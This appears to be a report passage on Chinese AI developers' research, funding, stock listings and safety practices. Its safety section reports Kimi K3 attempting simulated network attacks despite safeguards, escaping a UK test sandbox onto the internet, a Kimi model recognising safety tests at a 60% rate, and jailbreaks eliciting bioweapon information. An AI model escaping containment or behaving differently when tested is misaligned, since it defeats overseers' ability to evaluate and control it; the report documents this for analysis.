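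Progress on a unified model was slower. Step 3 could take in images but answered only in text. In August 2025 StepFun published NextStep-1, which generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. That brings image and text generation closer together, which is the sort of work the plan called for. Little public evidence suggests that StepFun has built the world model, the plan's final step.

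Duan Nan and part of the video team left StepFun two months before NextStep-1 came out. Video was probably the worst area for the company to lose people in, because a model that predicts the next moments of a video has to represent movement and cause and effect. The departures must have set back the work that was closest to a world model, though they don't prove that StepFun had given up on video.

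When Yin Qi became StepFun's chairman in January 2026, he took charge of overall strategy, fundraising and selling devices, while Jiang kept research and daily operations. According to Huxiu, the company's emphasis shifted that year from its technical route to making the business profitable. In October, StepFun began selling its own phone, which runs its own operating system, for 3,999 yuan (about $590). It now has to pay for hardware design, sales and repairs while it trains its next models.

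Jiang could argue, much as he did for devices in 2025, that a phone supports the plan because its cameras and sensors would expose a model to the physical world. But a phone company has to fix faults and meet delivery dates, and its researchers will be under pressure to help. StepFun seems to have kept its long-range goal while putting more of its new money and attention into products customers could buy that year.

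StepFun's published research also began to focus more on cost. Its engineers designed Step 3 together with the system that runs it and reported that one chip could produce up to 4,039 tokens a second, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek's V3 under the same conditions. This work was useful because the company supplied phone makers, who care a good deal about the cost of each answer.

### Baichuan from Omni to medicine

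Baichuan once had an ambition similar to StepFun's. In October 2024 it introduced Omni, a model with 7 billion parameters that accepted text, images, video and sound. A second version, released in January 2025, could also reply in speech. Turning such a small model into a leading general model would have taken far more data and computing power, and Baichuan left that work unfinished as it concentrated on medicine.

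Baichuan's first medical model, M1, was still an expensive research project, trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. That was more than Moonshot used for K2, though M1 had only 14 billion parameters. M2, released in August 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which fits press reports that Baichuan had stopped training base models.

Baichuan continued its own research after it began building on someone else's model. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a medical consultation, where a good doctor asks the right questions in a sensible order and no single reply is correct. For M2, Baichuan built a simulated patient that answers the model's questions and may be vague or omit details. A second program writes scoring criteria for each conversation, based on how doctors judge one another's work, and the medical model learns from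 the scores.

Baichuan tested M2 on HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which 262 doctors wrote the marking criteria. M2 scored 60.1, while OpenAI's much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 57.6. The doctors' criteria make HealthBench a better test than multiple-choice exam questions, but it still measures written conversations rather than patient outcomes.

Baichuan's simulated patient arguably counts as long-term research under the definition used here, because nobody knew whether training against one would produce a better medical assistant, and hospitals are slow to buy. Baichuan may even have been planning further ahead in medicine than Moonshot was in programming. But it gave up breadth, and once it stopped training base models, it also lost most of the benefit of methods such as Muon, and its progress came to depend partly on what Alibaba chose to publish.

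### DeepSeek's unassigned time

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed it for years. It had no outside investors waiting for the next launch, but it faced the same American export controls on chips.

In a session of nearly four hours with staff, Liang Wenfeng described how DeepSeek works. Tencent Technology obtained and transcribed the session, and *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) reports the main points. Liang said assigned work should take no more than half of an employee's time, and staff can do whatever they want with the rest. He said they have no performance targets. They generally don't work overtime, he said, because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek does "very few things".

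This is a founder's account of his own company, and he introduced the rule about half of his staff's time with the words "we hope". Staff would have noticed if he had invented the rule, though they may not have felt free to correct him. Moonshot also has no targets, so the real difference would be the unassigned time. Moonshot's staff could change jobs easily, but a recent graduate doing three jobs at once during a training run had little time for an idea of their own.

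Unassigned time at DeepSeek has produced at least one important result. In his July 2024 interview, Liang said multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's cache, began with a young researcher's own interest. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. The method helped start the price war, and Moonshot later used it in K2 and in the full-attention layers of Kimi Linear.

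That idea came from free time and a patient owner, but its purpose was still to save memory. DeepSeek has continued in the same direction. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a paper on AI agents, cites DeepSeek's report on V4, which is subtitled "Towards highly efficient million-token context intelligence". Almost the same subtitle would suit Moonshot's Kimi Linear.

### Did scarcity choose the research?

The companies may have done all this work on efficiency because resources were scarce. Moonshot had less computing power than its founder, Yang Zhilin, had hoped for. In February 2024 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁶ operations within a year. K2, seventeen months later, took about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of that. When computing power is so limited, a method that nearly halves the computing needed for training is very valuable.

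The comparison with DeepSeek suggests that the important shortage was of chips, not money. Both companies had limited chips and did much the same kind of research, but DeepSeek's funders were patient and Moonshot's investors were not. Moonshot's timing also supports this. Liu and colleagues published their Muon results in February 2025, so they must have begun the work while Moonshot was still spending heavily on advertisements, and Yang was already betting on long context when the company had just raised $1 billion. But even a company with plenty of chips would want these methods, because more efficient training also produces a better model for the same money. Scarcity probably made the work more urgent without being the only reason to do it.

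A less flattering explanation is that financial pressure led the companies to keep only the research that would soon lower costs. A rough test for Moonshot is how long its published research took to reach a flagship model.

| Method | Report | Flagship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | February 2025 | K2, July 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | K3, July 2026 | 9 months |
| Attention Residuals | March 2026 | K3, July 2026 | 4 months |

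These gaps are short, although each project began some time before its report. Muon went into the next flagship, so it doesn't meet the definition of long-term research, however uncertain it was at the start. Kimi Delta Attention meets it because Moonshot released K2.5 on the old design in January 2026, while the new one was still unproven at large scale, and kept working on a method that MiniMax had just rejected. Attention Residuals is a borderline case because only a programming model came out between the report and K3.

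Moonshot kept some room for uncertain work, but it published little that would take more than a year or so to become useful. Its investors' patience and the pace of the field may both have contributed to this limit, since a design that takes three years to perfect can be out of date before anyone uses it.

The explanation fits StepFun better. The parts of Jiang's plan that would add new abilities without soon earning money moved slowly and lost staff, while work on cheaper answers and a phone went ahead. Baichuan seems to fit best, since it stopped Omni and medicine offered customers. But its co-founder counted it among the companies with more than four years of cash, and its staff thought its general models had already fallen behind. Baichuan might therefore have abandoned Omni even if a hedge fund had funded it.

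## New funding and stock listings in 2026

MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun each raised at least $2 billion in 2026. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, and Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan planned to follow. None of the three had listed by early December, and StepFun had reportedly halted its plan after China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Shanghai's party chief.

These companies were already unlikely to go bankrupt in early 2025, and the new money made bankruptcy even less likely. It also meant the founders had to satisfy new parties, including public shareholders who could sell on any trading day, a stock exchange with disclosure rules, and government-owned funds.

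### How MiniMax's loss shrank and grew at once

MiniMax's shares began trading on 9 January under Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology companies. The company sold them at HK$165 each, the top of its price range, and raised about HK$5.54 billion ($710 million), according to *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (奇点湃, 2026), a commentary published on TMTPost. The price rose 109% on the first day.

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), an exchange filing, reports revenue of $116.6 million for the six months to June, up from $30.4 million a year earlier and more than the $79.0 million for all of 2025. The net loss narrowed by 11%, to $358.0 million. The adjusted loss, which leaves out some costs, more than doubled to $293.0 million.

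MiniMax's *2025年度報告* (2026), the Chinese version of its annual report, gives a net loss of $1.87 billion for 2025 but an adjusted loss of only $250.9 million. The two figures differ because of the preferred shares that MiniMax had sold to its early investors. Those investors could demand a buyback in some circumstances, so accountants treated the shares as debt. Whenever MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew and the company booked the increase as a loss, even though it paid out no money.

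When the company listed, the preferred shares became ordinary shares, which are not a debt, so the charge stopped. The table uses the filing's figures, in millions of dollars, as reported in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026). The third row is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 402.2 | 358.0 |
| Fair-value loss, mainly on preferred shares | 253.9 | 31.0 |
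| Staff share awards and listing costs | 9.6 | 33.9 |
| Adjusted loss | 138.7 | 293.0 |

The accounting charge fell by $223 million while everything else grew by $179 million, so the total fell by $44 million. The adjusted loss is a better measure of the business, though it makes MiniMax look slightly better than it should because it excludes share awards, which reduce existing shareholders' stakes in the company.

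Research spending caused most of the growth in MiniMax's adjusted loss. That spending rose from $124.3 million to $296.9 million, about two and a half times revenue, mostly because the company rented more computing for training. Revenue grew faster than research spending, so the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $4.56 to $2.51.

### From apps to business customers

In the first half of 2025, MiniMax's own apps brought in 70% of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, app revenue doubled to $42.6 million, while revenue from its API and other business services grew eightfold to $73.9 million, or 63% of the total. MiniMax attributes the growth to more paying developers and companies, heavier API use and its Token Plan, a subscription for using its models.

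The new revenue is less profitable than MiniMax's old business revenue was. In 2023, the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service) on business services was about 74%. In the first half of 2026, the whole company made a gross profit of $20.8 million, a margin of 17.9%. If the apps broke even, the margin on business services was about 28%. It was higher if the apps lost money, but it is unlikely to have been close to 74%. 奇点湃 argues that MiniMax grew by charging low prices, and notes that Morgan Stanley had forecast an overall margin of 29.5%.

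Yan Junjie told investors in August that annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million, about 80% of it from businesses, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). At first sight, this seems inconsistent with the accounts. Second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than in the first quarter, or about $75 million, which averages $25 million a month. An annual rate of $800 million requires almost $67 million a month, so MiniMax's monthly revenue would have had to grow to more than two and a half times that average in a few weeks.

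Yan's figure for MiniMax's annualised revenue may be accurate, since the company reported that customers used twenty times as many tokens in July as in January. But 奇点湃 reports a suspicion that MiniMax multiplied one week's revenue by 52, whereas other companies multiply one month's by 12. If so, a single good week could have inflated the figure. MiniMax's accounts for the second half of the year will show whether it was accurate, as Yan knew when he gave it. Moonshot's claims about its recurring revenue can't be checked this way until it publishes accounts.

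### Share prices and lock-ups

MiniMax's shares fell about 85%, from HK$1,330 on 18 March to HK$193.10 on 20 July, though they were still above the listing price. Yan could not lose his job over the drop, because he controlled most of the votes, but the share price set the value of his employees' shares and the terms on which MiniMax could raise more money.

MiniMax launched its M3 model on 1 June at twice the API price of its previous model, M2.7, and its shares closed down 15.7% that day. About a week later, MiniMax permanently halved the price, returning it to M2.7's level, and JPMorgan downgraded the shares.

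MiniMax probably made the cut because customers would not pay the higher prices, rather than because shareholders sold. Shareholders who want profit do not usually object to higher prices, so they probably sold because they doubted that customers would pay. They also had other reasons to sell. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) links to an earlier report that MiniMax began preparing a second listing, in Shanghai, on the same day, and to another that the shares of MiniMax and Z.ai almost halved over two weeks as their lock-ups neared an end. Because MiniMax was listed, investors' reaction was public within hours.

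A lock-up bars early shareholders from selling for a period after a listing. MiniMax's main lock-up ended on 9 July, freeing more than 48% of its shares for sale according to Caixin, or about 45% according to 奇点湃. The share price fell 18% that day. Z.ai's shares rose 13% when its lock-up ended the day before, so the end of a lock-up does not necessarily hurt a company whose holders want to keep their shares.

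MiniMax responded the next day by selling 35.6 million new shares at HK$268, a discount of almost 10%, and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. The two sales raised about $2 billion after costs. Existing shareholders who bought none of the new shares saw their stakes shrink by a tenth. Yan also announced that he would take no salary until MiniMax achieved artificial general intelligence. His holding was worth over $2 billion, so the sacrifice was small, but it suggests that he felt he owed shareholders a gesture.

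### How long MiniMax's money lasts

MiniMax held $1.32 billion at the end of June, and the July financing raised that to about $3.35 billion. That would last more than five and a half years if adjusted losses continued at their first-half rate of $586 million a year.

MiniMax used cash much faster in the first half than its adjusted loss suggests. Its cash rose by only $272 million, although the listing brought in about $710 million and new bank loans another $98 million, so a little over $500 million must have gone out. Equipment and advance payments for computing may explain the difference. At that rate, more than $1 billion a year, $3.35 billion would last about three years.

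The bonds could shorten MiniMax's runway. They fall due in 2027, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each. If the shares trade above that price, holders will probably make the exchange and MiniMax will keep the money. If they trade below it, as they did in late August at HK$314, holders will want about $830 million back, and the runway will fall to roughly two and a half years. MiniMax's share price now directly affects how much cash it has, which it did not when the company was private.

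### What MiniMax has to disclose

MiniMax's dealings with Alibaba now need approval from people outside the company. In August it asked shareholders to raise the three-year limit on its spending with Alibaba's cloud business from $375 million to $1.2 billion. Because Alibaba is a large shareholder, MiniMax called a meeting and provided an independent adviser for the shareholders with no stake in the deal, according to its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). The filing also let competitors see how much computing MiniMax expected to buy.

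Listing also makes smaller events public. When the chairman of the board's governance committee resigned in August, MiniMax had to disclose in *Resignation and Appointment of Independent Non-Executive Directors* (2026) that he was leaving because of other work. These disclosure duties take up managers' time and make concealment harder. They cover money and directors much more than how hard people work, and MiniMax's results do not show whether the listing made employees work longer hours.

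Some evidence suggests that being publicly listed added to the pressure on MiniMax to release faster. After Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, MiniMax's shares fell about 25% in two trading days. In August Yan told investors that MiniMax would speed up its whole release schedule. A private company would also have wanted to respond to K3, so the fall in the share price can't fully explain the decision, but Yan had now made a commitment that investors could check.

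### Moonshot changes its mind about listing

Yang Zhilin told staff in a letter at the end of 2025 that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to list. Investors then valued the company at $4.3 billion.

Moonshot has published no accounts, so estimates of how long its cash will last depend on assumptions about its spending. MiniMax is the most comparable company with audited figures. The estimates below assume seven yuan to the dollar, no new funding and constant spending.

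| Assumed yearly spending | In yuan | Runway from 10 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's adjusted loss for 2025 | 1.8 billion | 5.7 years |
| MiniMax's adjusted loss in early 2026, doubled | 4.1 billion | 2.4 years |
| MiniMax's estimated cash outflow in early 2026, doubled | 7.5 billion | 1.3 years |

The top row fits Moonshot's position when Yang wrote, since the company had about 300 staff and did not advertise heavily. The lower rows are closer to what it would need to grow as MiniMax did. Yang could truthfully tell his staff that the money was ample and still expect to raise more within a year or so.

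Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, and in June *阶跃星辰冲刺港股* (郭, 2026) still described it as having over 10 billion yuan and being in no rush to list. By July it had sent investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing, which could come within six months, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the company was closing a funding round at a valuation of $30 billion and planned another at up to $50 billion as early as August.

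In early September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO, which lets a company begin the exchange's review without publishing its accounts. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $50 billion and the total it has raised so far at more than $5.5 billion. Moonshot was still preparing in November and now plans to list in 2027.

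People familiar with the plan told reporters that Moonshot judged the time right to list after its recurring revenue reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April, and that it had been preparing before K3 came out. Its change of mind therefore does not appear to come from fear of running out of money. After its release, K3 attracted more customers than Moonshot's computers could serve, so the company needed more cash to rent chips. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) cites that need and a crowded queue in Hong Kong as reasons for considering Shanghai as well.

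Price was another good reason to hurry. To raise $3 billion when investors value the existing company at $50 billion, Moonshot has to sell

3 ÷ (50 + 3) = 5.7%

of itself. At the $4.3 billion valuation of late 2025, the same sum would have cost its owners 41%. A founder who has enough cash may still want to sell shares while they are this expensive, because the chance may not last.

A Hong Kong listing looked less certain by the autumn. Of the 15 companies that listed there from September to late October, nine fell below their issue price on the first day, according to 北京商报's *港股IPO接连按下暂停键* (2026). Several others postponed their listings days before trading. Analysts told the newspaper that investors had started to favour companies with predictable profits and cash flow. Moonshot has recurring revenue, which is not the same as either.

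There is little evidence that the new money changed how Moonshot treated its staff. Its reported headcount stayed at around 300 in the spring, which suggests that most of the spending went to chips. That would fit Yang's preference for many chips per researcher.

### Baichuan's smaller plan

Baichuan had about 3 billion yuan ($430 million) in cash, fewer than 300 staff and a plan to list in 2027. Ru Liyun's claim that the cash would last more than four years is plausible. Spread over four years, it comes to 750 million yuan a year, or 2.5 million yuan (about $360,000) for each of 300 employees. That would cover salaries and a good deal of computing at a company that adapts other developers' base models.

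Baichuan therefore has time, but medical products sell slowly, and a company that wants to list in 2027 needs respectable sales by then. As a private founder, Wang Xiaochuan could be patient about selling to hospitals. A listing date gives him a reason to favour products that sell sooner, though there is no evidence yet that he has done so.

### StepFun's chairman, investors and phone

StepFun announced a new chairman and a funding round together in January. The chairman, Megvii co-founder Yin Qi, also chaired Afari, a car technology company in Chongqing. Afari is controlled by a fund backed by the Chongqing government and the carmaker Geely, which was already one of StepFun's main partners.

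Reports differ on how much power Yin received. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) and Yicai's *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* report that he is responsible for overall strategy and technical direction. Caixin's *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* reports that he concentrates on selling AI in devices, while Jiang Daxin is responsible for research. If the first account is right, Jiang no longer has final authority over the research plan he wrote in 2023. Since January, the company has focused on devices and fundraising while Jiang has continued to present its models, which is consistent with either account.

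StepFun's January round raised more than 5 billion yuan ($718 million). TechNode's *Shanghai AI unicorn StepFun raises over 718 million in B round* (2026) lists as investors the investment arms of Shanghai and its Pudong and Xuhui districts, a fund from the city of Wuxi, and China Life's private equity business. The May round raised nearly $2.5 billion from investors including the contract phone makers Huaqin and Longcheer, the camera-sensor maker OmniVision, the phone maker ZTE and the Hong Kong government's investment company.

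On 13 July StepFun unveiled its phone, the STEPX Neo, with an operating system and an assistant designed around AI agents, according to 鉅亨網's *階躍星辰 新聞* (2026), a Taiwanese list of reports on the company. The phone went on sale in October at 3,999 yuan. Suppliers with a stake in StepFun stand to gain from orders for the phone. StepFun had turned to devices in early 2025, before they invested, but their investment made the strategy harder to abandon.

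The phone could quickly raise StepFun's revenue. Revenue was about 500 million yuan in 2025, and 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) gives a forecast of 1.2 billion for 2026. Selling 175,000 phones at full price would bring in the additional 700 million yuan, before retailers took their share. However, much of that would go on parts, and StepFun now competes with OPPO, Honor and ZTE, which install its models on their own phones. If one of them stopped using its models, StepFun could lose a steady customer for a few months of higher sales.

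### The listing that StepFun halted

State money affected StepFun's legal structure and later threatened its listing. Two people told Reuters in April that the company was moving its parent from the Cayman Islands to mainland China because it had so much state capital (*Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure ahead of IPO*). The move complicated the claims of the former employees who are suing over their options. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun might file to list in Hong Kong within the day, at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

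On 24 November China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai. Two people told Reuters that StepFun and another company, Infinigence, suspended their listing plans soon afterwards. Lianhe Zaobao summarised the Reuters report on 4 December in *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026). Chen was once president of Tsinghua University, where Yin studied, and had promoted technology startups founded by its graduates. The securities regulator is reviewing investments linked to Chen, including those of a $2.2 billion Shanghai fund run by a state company that had supported StepFun.

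Reuters found no wrongdoing by StepFun, according to *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026). Two of Reuters' sources expected some delays to ease once Shanghai had a new party chief. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics called such reviews an unavoidable risk of doing business in China, because investigators look at every major project a disgraced official touched.

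StepFun has enough money to wait out the political delay to its listing. It raised more than 20 billion yuan in 2026, which would last over two and a half years even if it spent as fast as MiniMax. The delay is harder on employees who hold options and on investors who expected to sell their shares. Late investors in Chinese startups often have the right to demand their money back if the company does not list by a set date. StepFun has not published the terms its May investors received, but if they have such a right, a long enough delay could leave the company short of cash.

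## Safety testing, legal risk and caution

Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 and released K3 in July. When British and American government testers told K3 to attack a simulated company network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the training data for its next model, K3.1 Pro. The company had plenty of money both times, so money alone can't explain the change.

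Testing a model, weakening it or delaying its release is better evidence of a company's caution than a pledge. Testing takes staff time, and a weaker model or a late release can reduce sales. Pledges are better documented, but a company can make one with almost no effort or expense.

### Two sets of promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded leading AI companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others.

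MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records the additions on 7 February. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan were not among them.

China had produced its own version two months earlier, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first seventeen companies to sign included MiniMax, under the name Shanghai Xiyu Technology, and Megvii, where much of StepFun's research team had worked. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan were not among them, though they may have signed later.

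The Chinese signatories promised to name a leader responsible for safety, have specialists attack their models before release to find weaknesses, and tell the public about limitations and risks. They also promised suitable safety measures for open models, a commitment that Singer notes is missing from the Seoul text. But the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, levels of danger at which a company must stop. The Chinese commitments require only "realistic safety risk baselines", so a company could meet them and still release a model that had done badly in tests.

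The Chinese pledge may matter more than its wording suggests. CAICT, an industry ministry think tank, helped create it, and Singer notes that earlier work by the same alliance preceded binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) extended the pledge that July to cover misuse of advanced models in high-risk settings. CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing, but its announcement did not name the signatories.

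MiniMax signed the Chinese commitments a month before DeepSeek released R1, and the Seoul commitments less than three weeks after the release. Competition evidently did not stop the company from making promises. MiniMax also had a commercial reason to make them, because it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, where customers and regulators might recognise the Seoul commitments.

Signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments obliged MiniMax to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) checked how far eight companies had carried out their promises, but it covered none of the four companies in this report.

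### Who does the safety work

Job advertisements could show whether a company hires people to do what it has promised. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covered six Chinese developers, including Moonshot and MiniMax but not StepFun or Baichuan. The study sorted research jobs into areas such as coding, companions and robotics but had no category for safety, so it doesn't show how many safety specialists Moonshot or MiniMax wanted.

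The advertisements show that the Chinese companies expected their staff to be young. Technical jobs at Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones. Wu and colleagues counted a job with no stated requirement as zero, but a gap of about two years remained when they left those jobs out. A recent graduate can run a safety test, but it is harder for someone in a first job to tell a founder that a launch should wait, especially at a company such as Moonshot, which apparently had no separate safety team.

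### What outside testers found

Outside tests are more informative than hiring data, and Kimi models have had several. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but trailed the leading American ones.

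The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test K3 the following July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One gave the model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measured how far it could turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. But K3 never took control of what the target runs, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved for an average of 20 flaws.

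The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. The network was deliberately built with a way in and had nobody defending it, so real companies would usually be harder targets.

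These results show that K3 was weaker at hacking than its leading rivals. More worryingly, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work. The scores can't be used to rank the companies' protections, because the American models were tested with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that refusals offer limited protection in any open model because anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can remove the training that makes the model refuse. Better refusals in K3 would have deterred casual misuse, particularly through Moonshot's own service, but not a determined attacker. To limit what such an attacker can do, a developer has to make the model less capable before publishing it, or not publish it.

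UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights four days later. Moonshot could point out that four closed models already on sale had completed the same simulated attack. The comparison is imperfect because their sellers could monitor customers and cut them off, while Moonshot could do neither once people had downloaded K3.

In a broader independent audit for Anzen Research, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 for honesty, persuasion, refusals and resistance to manipulation, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparison. Agarwal ran K3 on Moonshot's service with reasoning on and a filter active, then on another host with both off. The results differed so much that Agarwal considered any single score too unstable to use for policy. Because the host, reasoning and filter all changed together, the audit can't show how much effect the filter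 had on its own.

Good test results may also overstate how safely a model will behave for customers, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, placed models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, then looked for signs that they recognised a safety test. Moonshot's K2.6 scored 60% on this measure, according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026).

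Moonshot faced two embarrassing incidents that summer and autumn. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that K3 got out of a British test environment and onto the internet through a configuration fault, without causing direct harm. The fault was in the test environment, so the incident is weak evidence about how careful Moonshot was. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that the company opened an investigation in September after reports that people could get Kimi models to give dangerous information about biological weapons and violence.

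There is less outside evidence about MiniMax. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, assessed seven Chinese developers, including MiniMax and Moonshot, and found some immediate threats. It treats low prices and open release as dangers in themselves because they spread Chinese systems abroad. Someone who thinks open models are good for the world could accept its technical findings and still think much of its alarm is unwarranted.

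### What Chinese rules already compel

All four companies had to take some precautions, whatever their finances. Under rules from July 2023, anyone offering a public chatbot or image generator in China must register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says the process resembles licensing and checks systems for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had been registered.

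Much of the safety testing concerns politics. The advocacy group Human Rights in China writes in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* that China's technical standards treat departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. A company has to build its model or filters to prevent such departures before launch.

CAISI asked K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in several languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers supported. They supported about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Some of the difference may come from the Chinese text K2 Thinking was trained on, but it is also consistent with Moonshot having worked hardest on the answers its regulator would read.

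Moonshot's record on hacking looks quite different. The law required little in this area, and K3's safeguards did not hinder the testers. An October 2025 revision of China's Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT tested coding models around that time and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. Moonshot was therefore behaving much like the rest of its industry.

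### Companion apps and young users

MiniMax had the clearest conflict between growth and caution, in its companion apps Talkie and Xingye. The company earns more when users grow attached to its invented characters and keep coming back, but that attachment may itself harm lonely teenagers.

China's rules for AI companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that they cover products offering "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tutoring and productivity tools. When a user seems to be at high risk, for example because of suicidal thoughts, the company must take necessary measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a person to take over the conversation.

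That change could save a company considerable work, depending on how often alerts occur. Xingye had 6.6 million monthly users in December 2024. If one in a thousand triggered an alert each month, staff would handle about 220 cases a day. At an hour per case, MiniMax would need nearly 30 people on duty every day. If the rate were one in ten thousand, it would need three. MiniMax is large enough to pay for either team, but the larger one would be a noticeable cost for a single app.

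The Chinese rules matter less for Talkie, whose users are abroad. MiniMax was still advertising jobs in role-play and companion products in June 2026, three weeks before the rules took effect, so it had not given up on the business. But its consumer products, including video generation, fell from 70% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 37% a year later, and the companion apps supplied only part of that. Turning away young users or discouraging very long conversations would now probably cost MiniMax a smaller share of its income, which gives it less excuse not to do so.

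### The film studios' lawsuit

In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a US federal court. They alleged that its video service, Hailuo, generated their characters on request without permission. AI companies in such cases usually argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use. That argument is weaker when the complaint is about videos of famous characters, and companies can often prevent such videos by filtering requests and results.

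Filtering has a commercial cost, because people enjoy making such videos and may go to a competitor that allows them. It is a small cost beside the possible damages. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed. For 500 works, the maximum would be

500 × $150,000 = $75 million,

nearly as much as MiniMax's entire revenue in 2025 but only about 2% of the $3.35 billion it held after its July 2026 financing. An order to stop offering Hailuo in the United States might hurt more.

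The studios' lawsuit does not seem to have worried investors much. Four months after it was filed, MiniMax sold its shares at the top of their price range. In July 2026 it released H3, an open model for images and video. MiniMax can block a request on Hailuo, but not on a copy of H3 running on someone else's computer. Keeping H3 closed would have been safer, which suggests that fear of copyright claims was not guiding the company.

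### Copying from American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models to train their own models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and Anthropic's terms forbid it for competing models.

Anthropic's evidence about the volume of questions deserves some weight because the company can see what each account sent. But it has no access to the Chinese companies' training runs, and an account that sends many difficult questions might belong to a team copying Claude or comparing models, or to a business reselling access. Anthropic also competes with both companies and benefits if customers distrust them.

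After K3's release in July, US officials separately alleged that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied distilling K3 from any other model and credited its own innovations. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have influenced K3, given the dates. Fable 5 had gone on general sale only five weeks before K3's release, which left little time to gather its answers and train a model of K3's size on them.

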